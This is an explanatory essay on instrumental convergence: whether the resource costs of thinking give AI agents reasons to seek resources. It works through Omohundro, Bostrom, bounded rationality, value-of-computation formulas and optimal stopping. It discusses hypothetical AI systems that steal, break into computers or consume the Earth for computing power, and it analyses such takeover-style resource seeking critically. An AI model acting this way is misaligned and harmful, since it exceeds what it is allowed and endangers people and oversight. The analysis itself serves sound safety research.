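# Do the resource costs of thinking make AI agents seek resources?

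## The argument and the terms it uses

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims will share some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Writers on AI have used it since the late 2000s to predict what very capable systems would do, even when nobody knows what goals those systems will have. One version of the argument starts from the fact that thinking uses energy, time, memory and hardware. An agent that has to think to reach its goal therefore has some use for all of these, whatever the goal is.

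In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about a result. People and animals are agents, and on most accounts companies and chess programs are too. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. If someone saves up for a train ticket to see their sister, the visit is a final goal (or close to one) and the money is an instrumental goal.

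### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the resource argument its standard form. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in February 2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show the same few tendencies, which he called drives, including tendencies to protect themselves and to acquire resources.

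The argument draws on economics. A system with a goal takes the actions most likely to achieve it. One such action is to improve its own software, because a better algorithm keeps helping for as long as the system runs. A system that keeps improving itself will also remove inconsistencies in its preferences, since these waste resources. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who keeps driving between them without ending up better off. The result of these improvements is an agent that maximises expected utility. It gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, weights the numbers by probability, and picks the action with the highest total.

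In a talk in November 2007, Omohundro described a rational AI as a device for converting energy and matter into expected utility. He argued that for almost any goal, more input allows more output, so the agent has a reason to acquire more matter, space, time and free energy (energy that can still power something, unlike waste heat). He applied this argument to AI systems regardless of how they were built, including neural networks, genetic algorithms and theorem provers.

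The usual example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) pointed out that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid theft, so it could break into computers or rob banks to get these resources.

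The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its most quoted wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that attaining several instrumental values "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The paper discusses five candidates: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources.

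Bostrom's first reason for expecting agents to acquire resources is that resources help with physical construction. He brings in thinking a little later, when he says that extra computing power could run a superintelligence faster and for longer. He also discusses thinking under cognitive enhancement, but adds that an agent might prefer less knowledge and intelligence where having more has drawbacks.

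### An agent with nothing to build

Omohundro's 2008 paper also treats the two reasons together. Omohundro wrote that both computation and physical action require space, time, matter and free energy, and Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, quotes the passage as the central example in its article *Instrumental convergence*. Most of the famous thought experiments do not separate the two reasons either. An AI that exists to make paperclips, for example, needs metal for the paperclips, and would need it even if thinking used no resources.

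A theorem prover is a clearer case because its goal is purely mathematical and has no physical product. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) relays a speculation by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, about an AI tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. (It was open then; an AI-assisted proof settled it in November 2026.) Minsky suggested that such a system might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search through proofs more efficiently. The agent has no interest in the planet except as material for those computers.

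If thinking used no time, energy or memory, this agent would leave the planet alone. It could run through candidate proofs until it found one that worked. Omohundro made the same point about AI in general, which he said would be trivial without computational limits. A vision program, for instance, could feed every possible input to a graphics program and keep whichever one reproduced the picture. A real computer needs time and power to work on each candidate proof, and memory to store partial results. The agent therefore has a use for a second computer, a power station to run it, and a mine to supply materials for the parts.

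The arithmetic is easiest to see with an agent whose only final goal is to compute as many digits of pi as it can. Suppose each digit costs *c* joules and the agent has *E* joules to spend. It can compute *E*/*c* digits, and one more joule buys it another 1/*c*. If *c* were zero, energy would not limit the agent at all and the extra joule would be worthless. For any *c* above zero, however small, the extra joule is worth having. It is in fact worth more digits when *c* is small, so cheap thinking is not the same as free thinking. (Real algorithms spend more on later digits than on earlier ones, which changes the figures but leaves the extra joule with a use.)

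A proof, unlike the digits of pi, comes to an end, but a theorem prover could keep using resources to check it. Bostrom considered a similar case, an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that they met the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, and Bostrom said the agent would continue only if doing so had no relevant cost to it.

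### Three meanings of "drive"

Omohundro defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." The definition describes what a goal-directed system will do by default and doesn't require the system to have feelings. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that a person can sometimes resist through willpower. Filing a tax return helps people with many of their goals, mostly by keeping them out of trouble, but we wouldn't say that a typical taxpayer has a drive to file one.

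Hunger is a drive in the everyday sense. When an animal runs low on energy, it feels discomfort and looks for food without having to work out what food is for. Psychologists call such a drive homeostatic because it helps return some bodily quantity to its normal range.

Biologists also use the idea, since natural selection can favour a trait that brings in resources without any urge or reasoning. For example, a plant's roots may grow toward water even though the plant has no plan and, so far as anyone knows, feels no thirst.

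These meanings are easy to confuse because they often overlap in one creature. Humans feel curiosity, and selection presumably favoured it because information is useful. An AI that cared only about paperclips could seek information without feeling curious. According to Arbital, it would estimate how many more paperclips a given fact might lead to, and look for the fact if the number was high enough. Arbital compares expecting a separate drive for information to thinking that everyone aboard an aeroplane must enjoy buying tickets, when they bought them to get somewhere. Similarly, Omohundro's argument does not require a machine to have a built-in taste for resources, so finding no such taste would not refute it.

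### The usefulness claim and the pursuit claim

Bostrom's statement of the thesis joins two claims with the word "implying". The philosopher David Thorstad pulled them apart: Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls them Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Applied to resources, they come to this:

- **The usefulness claim:** resources would help with most final goals.
- **The pursuit claim:** most capable agents will in fact try to acquire resources.

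The pursuit claim is much stronger, and Thorstad disputes the step from usefulness to pursuit. For example, fluent Mandarin would help many people with many of their goals, but most of them never study it. The lessons would take too many evenings, a colleague already speaks the language, or the idea has never come up.

Arbital sets a standard between these two, requiring a strategy to be part of the *best* plan available. A $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco beats staying at home, but we shouldn't expect a traveller to buy it when a $400 ticket would also get them there. A class of strategies *X* is convergent if, for most goals *U*, the plan π with the highest E[*U* | π] lies in *X*, where E[*U* | π] is how well the agent expects to achieve *U* under π. Arbital suggests that "most" could mean at least 90% of the goals that a short computer program could specify, but admits that the threshold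 is arbitrary. Even if an agent's best plan includes acquiring resources, the agent may fail to find that plan, so meeting this standard does not by itself establish the pursuit claim.

Thorstad also notes that an agent can pursue money or power without pursuing very much of it, as most people with a monthly salary do. So the pursuit claim could be true even if agents acquired only modest amounts.

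### Running cost and upkeep cost

The running cost of thinking is what one more step of thinking uses up. For the theorem prover, it includes the electricity and time used to test one more candidate proof. The upkeep cost is what the agent must use to stay able to think, whether or not it is thinking. It covers rent on the machine room, power for idle computers, and replacements for failed parts.

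An agent can avoid running costs by stopping, so high running costs are a reason to be selective about which problems it thinks about. Upkeep costs drain its reserves even when it does nothing, and it can avoid them only by giving up some of its capacity to think. High upkeep costs are therefore a reason to secure a steady supply of resources or to shrink. As a small example of shrinking, Omohundro mentions that if storing a system's utility function (the list of how desirable each outcome is) took up a significant amount of memory, the system might do well to delete the parts it never expected to use.

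Resources also differ in whether they can be reused. Energy and time are gone once the agent has used them, but memory and processors become free again when a calculation finishes. The main drawback of using them is that the agent can't use them for something else in the meantime.

### The six premises

With these terms in hand, the argument from the cost of thinking to the pursuit claim has six premises:

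1. Thinking uses resources.
2. More thinking helps with most final goals.
3. So resources that support thinking help with most final goals.
4. The agent itself bears the cost of its thinking and can affect its supply of resources.
5. Acquiring more resources beats economising on them or thinking less.
6. Agents act on reasons of this kind.

Premises 1 to 3 establish the usefulness claim, at least for resources that support thinking. Premise 2 has exceptions, since a player who has already worked out noughts and crosses gains nothing from thinking about it further. Premise 3 follows from the first two only if the agent is short of the extra resource. A chess program with two seconds left on its clock, for example, will gain very little from a bigger hard disk.

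Premise 4 has two parts, and a system can satisfy one without the other. A pocket calculator uses electricity, but its owner buys the batteries, and running out of power doesn't hinder any goal of the calculator's. The chess program does lose something by thinking, because time it spends on one move is no longer available for the next. That gives it a reason to budget its time, but it can't add time to the clock.

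Economising is a strong alternative to acquiring resources, which makes it a challenge to premise 5. In the pi example, halving the energy used per digit helps exactly as much as doubling the energy supply. Omohundro's list of drives includes one toward efficiency, on the grounds that a system can raise its utility by finding better ways to do the same tasks with the same resources. An agent with an open-ended goal might well both economise and acquire. For such an agent, premise 5 requires only that, after the easy savings have been made, further effort achieves more through acquiring resources than through saving them. An agent with a modest goal may never reach the point where acquiring is more useful.

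Premise 6 concerns what goes on inside the agent. Bostrom expected more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons. According to Arbital, a program can recognise that more computing power is useful only if it represents itself as a program that achieves more when it runs on more resources. Arbital also describes how a system could come to seek resources without this reasoning. Programmers give the system more computing power, it does better at its task, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to the extra power. The system could then seek resources without understanding why they help, which is closer to the plant's roots than to the chess robot's plan.

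## Why costly thinking gives almost any goal a use for resources

The usual theory of rational choice assumes that thinking takes no time or energy. Its ideal agent picks the option with the highest expected utility without having to work out which one that is, so it would have no use for a faster computer. To test premise 2 (more thinking helps with most final goals) and premise 3 (so resources that support thinking help too), we need a theory in which agents can do only a limited amount of thinking.

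Real agents regularly run short of the resources they need for thinking. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope that would probably be eaten if it compared every possible escape route before running from a predator. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, objected that AI research had taken perfect rationality as its ideal even though no agent could achieve it.

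Bounded rationality means making decisions under such limits. In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed that people satisfice, meaning they look until they find an option that is good enough and then stop. In 1952 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished Type I rationality, which follows the rules of decision theory no matter what resources the reasoning uses, from Type II rationality, which takes those resources into account.

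### What one more computation is worth

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into a rule for when to stop thinking. In work that includes *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), they treated a computation as an action that costs something and may lead to a better decision. The value of computation is the expected improvement minus the cost. For an agent that will act straight after computation *c*, it comes to:

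value of *c* = E[max *U*(*a* | *b*′)] − max *U*(*a* | *b*) − cost(*c*)

Here *b* is the agent's current beliefs and *b*′ is its beliefs after the computation. *U*(*a* | *b*) is the expected utility of action *a* given beliefs *b*, each maximum is over the available actions, and E averages over the computation's possible results. The full definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) also lets the agent keep thinking after *c*, and subtracts the cost of that thinking too. The agent keeps choosing the most valuable computation until none has a positive value, then acts.

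Eric Horvitz and two colleagues at Stanford developed a similar measure for medical decisions. Their example in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. She may have mild respiratory distress or respiratory failure, and a computer has to recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. Using a ventilator needlessly could lead to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia, but untreated respiratory failure could stop her heart. The computer can calculate the probability of respiratory failure more accurately if it takes longer, but the delay may harm her.

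We can illustrate the rule with invented numbers. Suppose the outcome is worth 100 if the patient is not in failure and gets no ventilator, 80 if she is in failure and gets one, 60 if she gets one needlessly, and 0 if failure goes untreated. The ventilator is then the better choice whenever the probability of failure is above one third. The computer's current estimate is 0.3, so it would recommend no ventilator, with an expected value of 70. If it finished the calculation, its estimate would be either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability. At 0.1 it would still recommend no ventilator, worth 90. At 0.5 it would recommend the ventilator, worth 70. The average is 80, so finishing the calculation raises the expected value by 10, before accounting for the delay. The computer should finish if the delay would lower the expected value by 4, but answer now if the delay would lower it by 12.

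Extra thinking has value here only because it might change the recommendation. If the computer expected to end up at either 0.28 or 0.32, it would recommend no ventilator in both cases, so finishing the calculation would be worth nothing, even if it took no time.

Applying the rule takes thinking too. Calculating the exact value of a computation is usually intractable, as *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) notes, so programs approximate it. They often assume that the agent will act right after the next step, as in the formula above. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) object in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that an agent that weighs the resources its thinking uses must solve a new problem, typically harder than the original one. Solving that problem uses resources too, which the agent would also have to weigh,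 and so on without end.

They answer that the agent searches until it runs out of resources, without weighing utility against cost. An outside observer can then describe its choice *as if* it had made that trade-off. This is enough to support the claim that resources are useful to an agent, because that claim is about what would help the agent and doesn't require it to work out how much.

Training can also do some of the weighing in advance. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata and colleagues (2024) rewarded language models for reasoning that made the correct answer more likely and penalized them for every token (a word or piece of a word) of reasoning. The models learned to reason briefly on easy problems and longer on hard ones, according to Oh and Gobet (2025) in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*.

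Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) try to understand human cognition as the best use of limited computational resources. A mental shortcut that looks like a mistake may be a good strategy once we count the effort it saves. Oh and Gobet describe an application to memory, in which people trying to recall a name save effort by giving up sooner if they don't feel that they know it, since that feeling is a sign that the search may succeed.

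### Good's theorem on free information

If the delay in the ventilator example did no harm, finishing the calculation would be worth 10. Good proved in 1967 that free information is never worth less than zero to an agent that maximises expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof and describes earlier versions of the argument, including an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

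The proof is short. Suppose an agent can make a free observation with several possible results *k* before choosing among several acts *j*. Let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the expected utility of act *j* given result *k*, multiplied by the probability of *k*. An agent that looks first can choose the best act for each result, while an agent that doesn't look has to choose one act for all of them. Good's theorem compares the two:

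Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*)

The left side, for the agent that looks, can't be smaller than the right, because that agent can choose the same act whatever it sees. The two sides are equal only if one act is best for every result. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses similar reasoning to argue that free information never reduces what an agent can bring about.

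Thinking differs from observing, though. A chess player can work out that she can force checkmate without seeing anything new on the board. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of discovery, because it gives probability 1 to everything that follows from what the agent already knows. Horvitz and colleagues instead treat the result of a calculation as something the computer is uncertain about. Before it finishes calculating, the computer has probabilities for the different answers it might reach. If those answers, weighted by their probabilities, average to its current estimate (as equally likely answers of 0.1 and 0.5 average to 0.3), Good's argument works for thinking too.

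### When it is better not to know

The theorem assumes that the information is free and that looking at it doesn't affect the events on which the agent's success depends. The second assumption can fail when other people respond to what the agent knows.

For example, a shop assistant may be safer if she doesn't know the combination of the safe, provided that robbers know she doesn't, because they can't threaten her into opening it. Her ignorance works as a commitment, which she would lose by learning the combination.

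Agents whose thoughts others can read have a similar problem. Someone haggling over a painting may be better off not knowing that it is a lost masterpiece if the seller would notice their excitement. Software could be in the same position when others can inspect its code or reasoning.

An agent can also have the goal of not knowing something. A reader may want to reach the last chapter of a detective novel without knowing who the murderer is, and some people would rather not know whether they carry the gene for an incurable disease. Such an agent loses something it cares about by learning the answer, even if learning it takes no resources.

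Good's proof assumes that the agent has a single probability for each possibility. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not generalise to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as "somewhere between 20 and 60 per cent", under the plausible existing decision theories.

Premise 2 needs some qualification because of these cases, but most involve a particular piece of information. The shop assistant who is better off not knowing the combination would still benefit from thinking about which stock to order.

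### A budget for thinking

Good's theorem gives no idea of how much thinking a goal can use. For that we can use Ortega and Braun's model, in which an agent starts with default probabilities *p*₀(*x*) of choosing each option *x*. They describe what the agent would do without thinking, perhaps out of habit or by picking at random. Thinking changes them to new probabilities *p*(*x*), and the agent pays for the change. The cost is proportional to the relative entropy:

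*D*(*p* ‖ *p*₀) = Σ *p*(*x*) ln[*p*(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*)]

Relative entropy is zero if the agent keeps its defaults and large if the agent becomes very likely to choose something it would hardly ever have chosen by default. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

The logarithm follows from three assumptions Ortega and Braun make about the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities: the cost depends only on how probable the smaller set was, less probable sets cost more, and the costs of successive steps add up. Narrowing the possibilities to a half and then to half of that leaves a quarter, so reaching a quarter must cost twice as much as reaching a half. Only a logarithm satisfies these assumptions for all probabilities.

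They use a single gas molecule in a box as an example. Pushing the molecule into a fraction *p* of the box takes −*kT* ln *p* of work, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Pushing it into one half settles one yes-or-no question and takes about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Turning a train around to face north could also settle a yes-or-no question, but would use far more energy. So the energy needed depends on the machine as well as the amount of information.

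Ortega and Braun have the agent trade expected utility against information cost at a fixed rate. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) presents the same model with a budget instead. Let *V*(*K*) be the highest expected utility that the agent can reach with a budget of *K* nats:

*V*(*K*) = max Σ *p*(*x*)*U*(*x*), subject to *D*(*p* ‖ *p*₀) ≤ *K*

The best probabilities have the form *p*(*x*) = *p*₀(*x*)e^(β*U*(*x*)) / *Z*, where *Z* makes them add up to 1. The number β is zero when the agent has no budget and grows with the budget. As β grows, the agent becomes more likely to choose the options with the highest utility.

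*V* can't fall as the budget grows, because an agent with a larger budget can still do anything that a smaller budget allowed.

*V* also rises more and more slowly as the budget grows. An agent could toss a fair coin to choose between the best probabilities for a small budget and the best for a large one. Its expected utility would be the average of the utilities from the two budgets. Because relative entropy is convex, this mixture uses no more than the average of the two budgets. An agent with that average budget can therefore do at least as well, so *V* is concave.

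The curve goes flat once the agent is certain to choose a best option. If the best options have a total default probability of *m*, reaching certainty takes −ln *m* nats, and any further budget is useless. *V* rises all the way up to that point. Because the curve bends downwards, it can't rise again after levelling off, so if it levelled off any earlier, it would never reach its maximum.

In this model, thinking fails to help with a goal only if the agent's defaults already give the best available result, either because all the options are equally good for that goal or because the agent always chooses a best option without thinking. For any other goal, even a very small budget helps. The gain from a small budget *K* is roughly σ√(2*K*), where σ is the standard deviation of utility under the default probabilities, so the gain is larger when the options differ more in value.

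This proves a version of the usefulness claim, and the proof doesn't depend on the agent's goal. An agent that cares about paperclips and one that cares about poetry both gain from a larger budget, as long as their defaults sometimes make them miss a better option.

### The two-option case

Suppose an agent chooses between a right option worth 1 and a wrong option worth 0, and by default picks each half the time. Its expected utility is its success rate *q*, and reaching that rate takes ln 2 + *q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*) nats.

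| Success rate | Nats needed | Success gained per extra nat since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | – |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.18 |

The calculation illustrates how quickly the returns can shrink, but it doesn't describe the resources any real machine uses. Getting from 50 to 75 per cent takes less than a fifth of the total, while the last percentage point takes more than two fifths as much as those first 25. After one bit, or about 0.69 nats, the agent always chooses correctly and has no use for more.

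For a single decision, then, the usefulness claim holds for almost any goal, but the agent needs only a finite amount of thinking. This limit exists only if there is a best option that the agent has some chance of picking by default. Ortega and Braun also consider an agent that draws numbers at random and keeps the largest. If the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected result after *m* draws is *m*/(*m* + 1). Nine draws give 0.9 on average, 99 give 0.99, and 999 give 0.999. Another draw always raises the expected result, but the gain soon becomes tiny.

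Having a use for resources isn't enough to show that an agent will pursue them, since the drawbacks of acquiring them could outweigh the benefits to the agent. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also points out that agents have multiple goals and are not always willing to pursue one at the expense of all the others.

### What makes the need large

An agent that needs only one bit has little reason to seek resources, but agents usually have more than one decision to make. Suppose an agent faces a thousand separate two-option decisions like the one above. It needs 693 nats to get them all right. With only 131 nats, it does best to spread them evenly and get about 750 right. One more nat would then get it about 0.9 more right answers, whereas an agent with only one such decision could not use a second nat. An agent that expects to make decisions for years could use a great deal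 of thinking, even if each decision is simple.

The need also grows with the number of options, but slowly. If one option out of *n* is best and the agent is equally likely to pick any of them by default, it needs ln *n* nats of information to be sure of choosing the best. Going from two options to a million raises the requirement from 0.69 nats to 13.8.

The number of options may not matter if many of them are good. Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent that searched a million policies in random order until it found one that was good enough. The search time depended on the proportion of good policies, so adding more policies in the same proportions made no difference. An agent that will settle for anything in the top 1 per cent needs about 100 random draws on average, whether it has ten thousand options or a million.

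An agent can need enormous resources when good options are rare and it has to search for them blindly. If each random draw has probability *m* of finding a good option, the agent needs 1/*m* draws on average to gain only −ln *m* nats of information. The average number of draws therefore grows exponentially with the information needed.

A plan with twelve steps and ten choices at each step has a trillion possible versions, and choosing the right one takes 27.6 nats. If only one version works and the agent learns nothing from a partly correct plan, it will need about a trillion random attempts on average, which takes nearly twelve days at a million attempts per second. A thirteenth step adds only 2.3 nats but lengthens the search to nearly four months, which a second computer would cut to about two.

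Returns also shrink much more slowly in this case. For the twelve-step plan, the agent needs 13.1 nats for a 50 per cent chance of success, nearly half of what it needs for certainty. In the two-option case, it needed less than a fifth of the total to get halfway from its default success rate to certainty. An agent looking for one rare solution can therefore keep benefiting from extra thinking until it has almost found it.

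The theorem prover shows that nats can badly understate the resources that thinking uses. Whether a conjecture is true is a yes-or-no question, so choosing the right answer from even odds takes 0.69 nats, but finding the proof might take years of computing. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* uses relative entropy as a stand-in for any resource, on the grounds that using more of a resource must go with processing more information. That works for comparing budgets on a single task, but not for working out how many hours or processors different tasks need. Ortega and Braun left the connection with running time and memory to future work.

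Feedback can make a search much shorter. If each correct step in the twelve-step plan made a click, like the wheels of a cheap combination lock, the agent could find the steps one at a time in at most 120 attempts. That method would save far more time than a second computer would. But some problems have no known shortcut that always works. The ventilator computer, for example, has to calculate probabilities in a large network of medical facts. Horvitz and colleagues note that exact calculation in such networks is NP-hard, so in the worst case the time it takes can be expected to grow exponentially with the size of the network.

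An agent with a very large search to do benefits only from more of the resource it is short of, like the chess program with two seconds left on its clock. In *Artificial Agency Program*, Csaky (2026) proposes that a curious agent with limited resources should loosen whichever limit most holds back its learning, such as its computing power, memory or senses, as long as doing so is worth it. The paper is a working draft, and Csaky suggests experiments to test this hypothesis.

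## When the cost of thinking limits how much an agent should acquire

A household with a large heating bill can earn more money, spend less on other things, insulate its loft, or turn the heating down. Similarly, an agent whose thinking uses a lot of resources can acquire more of them, use less on other things, think more efficiently, or think less. Premise 5 is that acquiring more resources is better than the other three options.

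The cost of thinking doesn't by itself determine whether an agent should acquire more resources. It gives the agent a use for them, but it also makes each extra step of thinking less attractive. Resources usually cost something to get, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that obtaining them may also take time or provoke responses that make them less valuable.

### Balancing competing uses

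Omohundro's resource balance principle describes how a rational agent divides up its resources. Omohundro (2007) derived it in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* from the case of two programs sharing a fixed amount of storage. A program can often run faster by using more space. At the extreme, it could store every answer in a huge table and never calculate anything, but the gains usually shrink as the program grows.

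Suppose an extra megabyte would make a sorting program two seconds faster, while losing a megabyte would make a search program one second slower. Moving a megabyte from search to sorting then saves one second overall. The agent should keep moving space until an extra megabyte would save both programs the same amount of time. If *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the running times of the sorting and search programs, *S* is the total space and *s* is the sorting program's share, the total time is lowest where *T*₁′(*s*) = *T*₂′(*S* − *s*).

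The same reasoning works for anything with competing uses. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, applied it to the sizes of the heart and lungs, and to memory. A system should store in full a lesson about tigers that could save its life, compress less useful memories, and forget experiences that will never matter again.

Under this principle, an agent whose thinking uses a lot of resources should compare how much it would gain from a little more effort spent acquiring resources with how much it would save from the same effort spent using fewer. If an hour spent improving its software would save more energy than an hour of looking for fuel would bring in, it should improve the software. Acquiring more isn't always the better choice, so whether premise 5 holds depends on the returns to each.

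A system spends resources on a software improvement only once, as Omohundro notes, whereas a power station keeps needing fuel and repairs. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) also expected the drive toward efficiency to lead to data compression and physical movements slow enough to waste little energy.

Whether saving energy on computation reduces an agent's need for resources depends on its goal. An agent that wants exactly a million digits of pi needs half as much energy if it halves the energy used per digit. An agent that wants as many digits as possible has more reason to acquire energy after the same saving, because each extra joule produces twice as many digits.

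An agent can also run out of ways to save computation by improving its software. Omohundro describes a theoretical algorithm, published by Marcus Hutter in 2002, that takes at most about five times as long as the fastest possible algorithm on large enough versions of any well-defined problem. An agent that already had this algorithm could cut its running time on those problems by at most about four-fifths by finding a better one. The algorithm isn't practical, but it illustrates how the remaining savings from better software could become small. An agent that still wanted to do more would then need more hardware.

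### The best design for a given computing budget

For many problems, more hardware doesn't help much either. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, gives a formula for how much computing a perfectly rational choice would take. If a system has *A* possible actions and *S* possible sensations at each of *N* steps, the obvious method takes on the order of *N* × *Sᴺ* × *Aᴺ* operations. With ten actions, ten sensations and ten steps, that is about 10²¹ operations, or roughly 30,000 years at a billion per second. Planning for an eleventh step would take 110 times as long, so an agent that acquired a hundred times as much computing power still couldn't look one step further ahead in the same time.

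Omohundro therefore asked which design would do best with a given amount of computing. With almost none, a system can only repeat one fixed action. With a little more, it can react to what it senses by looking up a response. As computing increases, the best design adds simple learning, then memories of particular events, then planning, then reasoning about its own reasoning. With still more computing, the best design is a system that redesigns itself and, finally, a perfectly rational one.

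The best design also depends on the environment. A system that always moves left is perfect if the reward is always at the far left, but one choosing between two levers with unknown payoffs needs to be able to learn. Omohundro expected diminishing returns here too, ending at full rationality. On this account, a designer should stop adding computing power when the benefit of a little more would only equal the value of the resources it uses.

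Omohundro nevertheless concluded that weaker systems would be driven to increase their resources until they could act fully on their motivations. This doesn't follow from the sequence of designs. The system that always moves left would gain nothing from a memory, so it has no reason to get one. Other systems would do better with a more elaborate design, but the improvement might be worth less than the resources it would take.

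### A stopping example

The cost of thinking affects how many resources an agent should devote to it. Take the agent that draws numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps the largest. As an illustration with invented costs, suppose each number is the value of an option and the agent decides in advance how many to look at. The largest of *n* draws averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so the *n*th draw adds 1/[*n*(*n* + 1)] on average. The agent should keep adding draws as long as the next one adds more than it costs.

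At a cost of 0.01 per draw, the agent should stop after 9 draws, because the ninth adds about 0.011 and a tenth would add only 0.009. At a cost of 0.0001, it should stop after 99.

| Cost per draw | Draws | Average value of the best | Total spending | Value minus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.2 | 0.467 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
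| 0.0001 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

An agent uses the most resources on thinking when each draw takes a lot of resources but is still barely worth making. If a draw took any more, the agent would act without thinking. As each draw takes fewer resources, the agent makes more draws but uses less in total. Between the last two rows, the number of draws rises elevenfold while total resource use falls from 0.09 to 0.0099.

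Whether the agent then uses more or less energy depends on why each draw became easier. If the agent found a method that needs a hundredth of the energy per draw, it uses about a ninth as much energy in total as before. If energy became a hundred times easier to acquire, each draw still uses the same amount, so the agent acquires eleven times as much energy to make eleven times as many draws.

The agent should also spend more on thinking when the stakes are higher. If the options were worth up to 100 instead of 1 and each draw still cost 0.01, the agent should again make 99 draws. The total cost would be 0.99, eleven times the total for options worth up to 1 at the same cost per draw.

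The table also shows the most that extra computing power could be worth to the agent. At a cost of 0.01 per draw, the agent ends up with 0.81 after costs. Unlimited free thinking would raise that to 1, so the agent shouldn't give up more than 0.19 for any amount of extra computing power. At 0.0001 per draw, that limit falls to about 0.02.

An agent can do better by deciding after each draw whether to continue than by choosing the number of draws in advance. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out the best rule for this. The agent should keep drawing until it finds an option so good that one more draw would improve on it, on average, by no more than the draw costs. In the example with a cost of 0.01, the agent should accept anything above about 0.86. On average, it will make about 7 draws and end up with 0.86 after costs, compared with 0.81 when it chooses the number in advance.

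*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies this idea to language models. A common way to get a better answer from a model is to generate a fixed number of answers, score them all and keep the best. The paper instead tests a stopping rule that uses the scores so far to estimate whether another answer is likely to be worth generating. The rule matched the quality of the fixed-number method with 15 to 35 per cent fewer answers on average. A user who wanted only that quality could rely on this saving instead of buying extra computing power.

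### A ceiling on spending

In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) proved a more general limit for decisions where the value of the outcome has an upper and a lower bound. Under the best policy, the average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. The value of perfect information is how much the agent would gain, on average, from learning for certain which option was best.

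In the ventilator example, the patient has a 0.3 chance of respiratory failure, and withholding the ventilator has an expected value of 70. A doctor who knew for certain whether the patient was in failure could always choose correctly, which would raise the expected value to 94, so perfect information is worth 24. If each minute of calculation lowered the expected value by 2, the best policy would calculate for no more than 12 minutes on average, however powerful the computer.

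The limit applies to the average amount of thinking, so individual cases can exceed it. Hay and colleagues describe an agent choosing between an option that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. If each simulation uses little enough compute, the agent should keep testing the uncertain option until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. Successes and failures could keep cancelling out, so no fixed number of simulations is guaranteed to be enough. But the chance that the agent is still testing falls exponentially with the number of simulations.

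### Problems with no best answer

These limits depend on there being a limit to how good an option can be. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, studied searches that may have no such limit. He modelled economic growth as a search through ideas, each of them a combination of existing ingredients, like a recipe. Most combinations are no good. (When Paul Romer presented similar calculations at a seminar, George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of them weren't like chicken ice cream.)

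After *K* independent draws, the chance that the next one beats them all is about 1/*K*, whatever the distribution. But how much better the new best option is likely to be depends on the distribution. If values lie between 0 and 1, the best can only get closer to 1. An exponential distribution has no upper limit, but very good options quickly become rare, and the best value grows in proportion to the logarithm of *K*. In a Pareto distribution, which economists use to describe wealth and the sizes of cities, a few options are far better than the rest, and the best value grows like *K* to the power 1/β, where a smaller β means more extreme values.

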